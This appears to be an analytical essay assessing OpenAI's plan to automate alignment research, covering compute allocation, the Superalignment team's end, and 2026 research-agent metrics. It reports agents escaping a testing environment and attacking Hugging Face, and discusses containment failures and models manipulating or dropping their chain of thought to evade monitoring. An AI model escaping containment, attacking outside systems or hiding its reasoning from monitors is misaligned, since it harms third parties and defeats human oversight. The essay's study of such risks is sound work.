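| Nothing | 25 | 500 | 1 to 20 |
| Everyone does ten times as much | 250 (equivalent) | 5,000 (equivalent) | 1 to 20 |
| 1,000 AI workers, 5% on alignment | 75 | 1,450 | about 1 to 19 |
| 1,000 AI workers, 20% on alignment | 225 | 1,300 | about 1 to 6 |
| 1,000 AI workers, 50% on alignment | 525 | 1,000 | about 1 to 2 |

The ratio between the two fields stays the same if both multiply their output by ten, but if both get the same number of extra workers, the smaller one gains far more relative to its size, and Leike's claim is correct. But a company has to decide to split its computing power that way. In this example, alignment had 25 of the 525 human workers, or about 5%, so its share of the work grows only if it gets a larger share of the AI workers than that.

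The starting ratio of alignment to capabilities researchers therefore matters as much as how the AI workers are split. *My thoughts on OpenAI’s alignment plan* estimated that OpenAI had about 30 researchers working mainly on alignment and 100 on capabilities. With those numbers, giving alignment 20% of 1,000 AI workers would slightly worsen the ratio, from 1 to 3.3 to 1 to 3.9. *Nobody’s on the ball on AGI alignment* (2023) counted only about seven people on OpenAI's scalable alignment team, out of about 400 at the company, so 20% would be a huge improvement. The estimates differ largely because the second covers a single team and the first covers everyone working mainly on alignment.

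Leike's claim could still be partly right because of diminishing returns. If alignment has more easy discoveries left because it is more neglected, the same tenfold increase in effort would bring more progress there than in capabilities. Leike suggested to Filan that capabilities research might have few easy efficiency gains left, but he called this an open question.

### Moving compute between the fields

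Leike's December reply about compute amounts to an argument that companies will choose a good split between alignment and capabilities. In 2022 alignment research mostly lacked talented people, and there were too few experts for companies to hire. Once AI does much of the research, a company can move chips to alignment whenever its alignment methods look inadequate. Leike thought asking for more chips would be much easier than asking colleagues to stop work they were excited about. He also expected developers to agree, since everyone building AGI wants it to be aligned with them.

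*My thoughts on OpenAI's alignment plan* agrees that compute is easier to ask for. But if the same AI can do both alignment and capabilities research, someone still has to tell the capabilities researchers to stop using it while alignment catches up. Compute can also be moved away from alignment as easily as towards it, whereas a human alignment researcher who cares about the problem may refuse to be reassigned or may quit.

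According to the post, companies will probably use their assistants mainly for capabilities by default, because they want revenue and fear that a less careful competitor will catch up within months. They also won't know for certain whether a given system is aligned, so people who sincerely want a safe system can still spend too little on making it safe. Even concern for alignment can become a reason to build more capable AI. If the current model doubles the speed of alignment research and a slightly larger one might increase it tenfold, a well-meaning researcher could argue for training the larger one.

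A commenter on *Thoughts on the OpenAI alignment plan* offers a partial defence that they don't fully believe. An alignment team may have little influence over its company's direction, but it can build the tools for automated alignment research now. If an alarming incident later changes the company's priorities, those tools could make it possible to do a lot of alignment work quickly. This is a reasonable case for doing the work, although the benefit depends on a change that the team doesn't control.

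Pachocki wants OpenAI to direct its automated research towards alignment, and he also hopes companies will voluntarily slow down until they have shared safety standards. That means asking people to stop, which Leike had hoped to make less necessary.

### Progress that comes from compute

Leike's remaining reply was that progress in machine learning comes mostly from using more computing power, so faster research would change less than people fear. He cited trends showing that the compute used in AI doubled every 3.4 months, while the efficiency of the methods doubled only every 16 months. These trends date from the 2010s and don't show how the two compare today. Leike gave the argument little weight because the trend might not continue and someone might discover a much better architecture.

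Even on the old figures, the protection is limited. Compute doubled about 3.5 times a year and efficiency about 0.75 times, for a total of about 4.3 doublings. If AI made efficiency research ten times faster and compute kept growing as before, the total would rise to about 11 doublings a year, making overall progress 2.6 times faster. If compute and efficiency had each been doubling once a year, the same change would make progress 5.5 times faster. This all assumes that a doubling of efficiency is worth the same as a doubling of compute.

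They also assume that research can speed up tenfold without more chips for experiments, which is doubtful. Pachocki also thinks compute drives progress. He sees new algorithms largely as discoveries people make while scaling up, and notes that algorithmic progress tends to go with access to compute. This supports Leike, because a huge number of AI researchers sharing a fixed supply of chips would spend much of their time waiting to run experiments. But alignment researchers who train models would have to wait too.

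A deeper conflict with Leike's argument about moving chips between fields is that if a company can turn compute into alignment research, it can also turn compute into capabilities research. Growth in compute and progress in research would then no longer be separate, as they used to be. Pachocki calls automated research "a more dramatic form of scaling intelligence with compute", and expects AI to improve the hardware as well.

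Leike gave Filan another reason to expect some time to react. Training a large new model usually takes a few months, and the existing system can work on alignment in the meantime. This argument was stronger in 2023, before reinforcement learning became such a large part of training. Leike's own examples of very fast progress, AlphaGo and the systems that learned to play Dota and StarCraft, all relied on reinforcement learning and improved a lot from week to week.

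He considered a fast takeoff, in which AI improves itself very quickly, "reasonably likely". To keep up, he wanted automated researchers that could do thousands of years' worth of alignment work every week. Even two thousand years of work a week would take about 100,000 AI workers running at human speed, on chips that the company could otherwise use to make its next model more capable.

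## What OpenAI did from 2023 to 2026

Before it had any automated researchers to run, OpenAI publicly pledged to use 20% of the chips it held or had ordered by July 2023 for aligning superintelligence. Leike told 80,000 Hours that summer that the compute was for that problem and "not necessarily for this particular team", because another team might use most of the chips to scale up a method that worked.

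One listener asked whether OpenAI was increasing its investment in capabilities much more than in alignment. The interviewer, Rob Wiblin, added that some people thought a fifth of the compute secured by 2023 might be small compared with a fifth of what OpenAI had later. Leike answered that the pledge should be compared with the company's earlier spending on alignment, and that it was much more than a threefold increase. His comparison is a fair measure of OpenAI's seriousness, but the listener's matters more here because alignment has to keep up with capabilities.

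Suppose OpenAI had 100 units of compute in the first year and doubled its total every year. The pledge is then worth 20 units, but it's unclear whether that means 20 units a year or 20 spread over four years. A person familiar with the team's work described several possible readings to Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, and the shares come out as follows:

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 |
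|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total compute | 100 | 200 | 400 | 800 |
| 20 units every year | 20% | 10% | 5% | 2.5% |
| 5 units every year | 5% | 2.5% | 1.25% | 0.6% |
| 1 unit a year, then 17 in the last | 1% | 0.5% | 0.25% | 2.1% |

Even on the most generous reading, OpenAI could keep its promise while giving alignment only 2.5% of its compute in the final year.

### Whether OpenAI delivered the 20%

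Half a dozen people told Kahn that the Superalignment team got far less compute than promised. It had an ordinary compute budget, which the company reset every quarter. Researchers could ask for extra chips between budgets, but these people said OpenAI's leaders routinely turned the team down. One of them said the shortage held back the team's more ambitious ideas. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's request for comment.

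Leike said much the same on the record when he resigned in May 2024. He wrote that his team had been "sailing against the wind" and was sometimes "struggling for compute", and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Five of Kahn's sources said the shortage got worse after November 2023, when the board, with Sutskever's vote, briefly fired OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Sutskever never returned to work, and the team lost the person best able to argue for its share of compute. Another source said the team had been short of compute from the start.

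Kahn's sources were anonymous and described only one team, while the pledge covered work on the problem anywhere in the company. OpenAI does not appear to have published its own count. The four years also run until July 2027, so the company could still deliver most of the compute at the end. But it seems very likely that OpenAI did not provide the 20% at anything like an even pace while the team existed, and outsiders can't tell how much compute it has provided since.

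The episode also counts against Leike's expectation that alignment researchers could just ask for more chips. He had told 80,000 Hours that he was "pretty confident" a good plan would get his team a lot more compute, and that if asking for chips were all it took, "we've mostly won". Less than a year later, his team was struggling to get compute that OpenAI had publicly promised. He had expected chips to be easy to shift between fields once AI was doing much of the research, which was not yet the case in 2024. But automation also makes chips more useful to capabilities researchers, so the competition for them may get worse.

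### The end of the Superalignment team

Sutskever and Leike left within days of each other in May 2024. OpenAI then told the roughly 25 remaining members that it was disbanding the team and moving them elsewhere in the company. Goldman (2024), citing Bloomberg, reported that the team's work would become part of OpenAI's broader research.

Holmes reports in *Why OpenAI's Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea* that OpenAI said it had moved these researchers into its main research arm. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, thanked Leike and called for rigorous testing, a "very tight feedback loop" and "harmony of safety and capabilities". The move has some merit, since alignment researchers need access to the newest models. But Leike had set up the team to work on "alignment problems that we don't really have yet", and testing the next product doesn't replace that work. Merging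 the teams also makes it harder to see how much OpenAI spends on alignment.

More people left over the following months. By August 2024, nearly half of OpenAI's AGI safety staff had left, according to Fortune's *Exodus at OpenAI* (2024).

In May 2026 Rosie Campbell, a former member of OpenAI's AGI Readiness team, testified for Elon Musk in his lawsuit against the company. She said OpenAI told her at the end of 2024 that it was dissolving her team and would disband Superalignment too (The Mendocino Voice, 2026). She thought OpenAI would find it difficult to achieve its mission without such teams' work. Press reports from May 2024 are probably more reliable on when Superalignment was disbanded, because reporters wrote them at the time. The report of Campbell's testimony doesn't mention the 20% pledge.

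### From an alignment researcher to an AI researcher

In October 2025 OpenAI set new targets of building an automated "research intern" by September 2026 and an automated AI researcher by March 2028. The 2023 plan had been for an automated alignment researcher, while the new system is meant to advance both alignment and deep learning, the technique behind modern AI.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 6 September, declared that the company had met the intern target. It defines an intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The 2028 system, as Kahn describes it, would choose its own research questions and need less supervision.

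These dates are late compared with the 2023 plan. Leike had wanted the automated alignment researcher mostly finished by mid-2026, about when OpenAI got its intern. The full researcher is now due eight months after OpenAI's original target date for solving superintelligence alignment.

OpenAI thinks the general system will help with alignment because an automated AI researcher "can also be an automated safety or alignment researcher". It is plausible that such a system could do alignment research. But it could also work on capabilities, so AI progress might already be accelerating rapidly by the time it was ready, an objection Leike discussed in *Why I’m optimistic about our alignment approach*. OpenAI's argument doesn't establish how much of the system's time the company will give to alignment.

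Alignment is still part of the stated plan. *Building standards for the next phase of AI* (21 September 2026) gives OpenAI's first goal as building the automated researcher, working with it repeatedly on alignment, and finding ways for people to stay involved. In that order, OpenAI would have to build the general researcher before most of the alignment work could be done.

### What OpenAI's figures measure

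By mid-August 2026, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* explains that this means 24.8 hours of agent time, added up across agents that often run in parallel, for every eight hours of human work. The figure measures running time, although Kahn called it more than three days of "research output". Six hours an agent spends on a failed approach count as much as six hours spent on a discovery.

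The figure covers the whole research organisation, including people who build infrastructure or manage projects, and OpenAI doesn't separate alignment from capabilities. If a tenth of these people work on alignment, an average of 3.1 agent-workdays a day could mean that each of them uses 1 while everyone else uses 3.3, or that each of them uses 10 while everyone else uses 2.3. Differences this large are realistic, since the median researcher uses agents worth a little over $600 a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers, while the top tenth use more than $7,000 worth.

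OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge whether agents had completed researchers' requests, excluding cases with an uncertain outcome. By this measure, success rates generally rose between January and July for tasks of several lengths. But over half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. High-level planning made up a tiny share of what the agents wrote, and OpenAI reports that people still set research priorities and judge which results to pursue.

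In November, OpenAI published a second instalment, subtitled "The jagged frontier", which also examined where its agents still perform unevenly. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports OpenAI's finding that its agents finish 46% of the delegated research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. This seems low for a system that can supposedly handle work lasting a few days, though an unreliable intern can still be useful.

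The number of experiments per researcher is also the highest since OpenAI began counting in January 2025. OpenAI cautions that its compute grew a lot over that period, and that the parts of research that are hardest to automate will increasingly limit how fast research goes. If alignment research has more of those parts, as Bowkis and colleagues argue, the same agents will speed it up less than capabilities research. OpenAI could test this by publishing the success and intervention rates separately for the two fields. It already sorts agents' work by stage of research, using Epoch AI's list of tasks, but a stage such as "run experiments" occurs in both fields.

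### The July 2026 incident and where the compute went

In July 2026 a group of OpenAI's agents broke out of a testing environment and attacked another AI company, Hugging Face. OpenAI responded by pausing reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release while it strengthened security and monitoring. Some other research continued under tighter controls.

A further restriction gives unusually direct evidence on whether compute can move between uses. On 7 August, preliminary tests suggested that OpenAI's new model, Astra, might have critical hacking abilities, so the company limited where researchers could run it. OpenAI reports that over the following week, the chips allocated to Astra-class models fell by 59.2% and those allocated to other models rose by 17.2%. The other models gained about 85% as many chips as the Astra-class models lost.

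Those percentages imply that Astra-class models had been using roughly a quarter of the chips in the workloads OpenAI analysed. Out of every 100 chips:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Astra-class models | 25.5 | 10.4 |
| Other models | 74.5 | 87.3 |
| Total | 100 | 97.7 |

Leike was therefore right that a company can reassign chips quickly. But these chips moved between classes of model, and OpenAI doesn't report whether any went from capabilities to alignment. It concludes that compute freed by new controls "will naturally be channeled into alternative uses". Unless someone reserves that compute for alignment, it will presumably go to whichever project is ready to use it. That will usually be a capabilities project, because OpenAI has many more capabilities researchers than alignment researchers.

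The data cover one week and only reinforcement learning. Teams were still recovering from the July pause, so some of the increase in other work might have happened anyway. During the pause, most of the chips used for Astra-class experiments went to runs testing safety and security improvements. A company can evidently redirect compute to safety when its leaders insist, but here they did so after an attack, and much of the work was on security rather than alignment.

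### The safeguards Leike had assumed

In December 2022 Leike argued that an automated alignment researcher would be easier to make safe than a general-purpose agent, partly because developers could restrict it in several ways. One was "targeted brain damage", which meant deliberately removing abilities the system didn't need. Few of these restrictions apply to OpenAI's systems in 2026.

| What Leike assumed in 2022 | OpenAI's systems in 2026 |
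|---|---|
| Better than people in only a few fields | General models, including one that OpenAI rates a critical cybersecurity risk |
| No internet connection, and no need to run arbitrary code | Agents that write code, run experiments and use tools; some attacked an outside company |
| Little agency and no long-term goals | Agents that work for hours and launch other agents, though people set the priorities |
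| No lasting memory | Not addressed in OpenAI's September report |
| No need to compete in a market | Researchers use Codex, a coding agent that OpenAI also sells |

Leike was describing a specialised system, not promising that every future OpenAI agent would have these limits. OpenAI went on to build a general system, and his safety argument doesn't apply to it. For instance, when the research tool is also a product, making it slower or less capable for safety reduces the company's sales.

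He had also admitted that such safeguards would not hold a very intelligent system that wanted to escape, and would add to the safety margin only "for a while". Pachocki now says models are becoming superhuman at breaking into and out of computer systems. The Hugging Face attack came from a testing environment, so it isn't direct evidence about the agents that help researchers, but it shows that OpenAI's containment could fail.

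OpenAI's most advanced model reached the company's critical level for hacking while OpenAI's research agents still needed frequent help with a day's work. At least one dangerous ability has therefore arrived well before the full automated researcher, the order that would make OpenAI's plan hardest to carry out safely. A critical rating doesn't mean that a model will cause a catastrophe.

OpenAI now relies more on monitoring its agents and being able to stop them. Its *Safety* news page lists Control Room, which OpenAI introduced on 9 November 2026 as a way to "track and stop AI workloads". This approach can work with far more capable agents than Leike's restrictions would allow, as long as the monitoring detects problems in time.

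### Pachocki's warning

OpenAI monitors its models mainly by reading their chain of thought, or written reasoning. Pachocki explains that the company tries to reward a model for its results without rewarding or penalizing this reasoning, so that training gives the model no direct incentive to hide bad intentions there. Leike had set a similar condition for the validation tests in the 2023 plan.

OpenAI is finding that condition harder to keep. Agents increasingly mix their reasoning with messages to people, tools and other AI systems, and OpenAI has to supervise many of those messages. Training can then affect the reasoning that the company wanted to leave untouched. Models are also becoming more able to manipulate their reasoning or do without it. Both changes make the method less reliable, and Pachocki expects AI progress to be increasingly limited by how far monitoring can be trusted.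 He hopes monitors with direct access to a network's internal activity will help.

He also has no satisfactory theory of how models carry their training over to new situations, which the Superalignment team had hoped to understand. He thinks researchers are unlikely to develop one soon without help from more powerful AI. In the Hugging Face incident, for example, the agents observed a limit on manipulating people but took other actions that went against the spirit of values OpenAI had taught them elsewhere. Pachocki calls GPT-6 Astra "significantly better aligned" than GPT-5.6 Sol. But OpenAI shares his doubt that alignment will keep pace with capabilities, and writes that it doesn't yet know how to reach full recursive self-improvement safely.

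Pachocki believes no company has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly "at maximum speed for much longer". Besides voluntary slowdowns, he wants mandatory safety standards enforced by outside auditors, governments or international bodies. Yet his strongest reason for continuing to train smarter models quickly is that people need them for defence against other AI. Kahn calls this circular. The argument is only partly circular, because a company can need defences against systems that others will build anyway. Pachocki adds that this need must not excuse recklessness. But if every leading company reasons this way, each one's defensive model gives the others a reason to speed up. Pachocki wants companies and governments to coordinate so development can slow down as needed to build confidence in alignment and monitoring, but he does not propose delaying OpenAI's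 March 2028 target.
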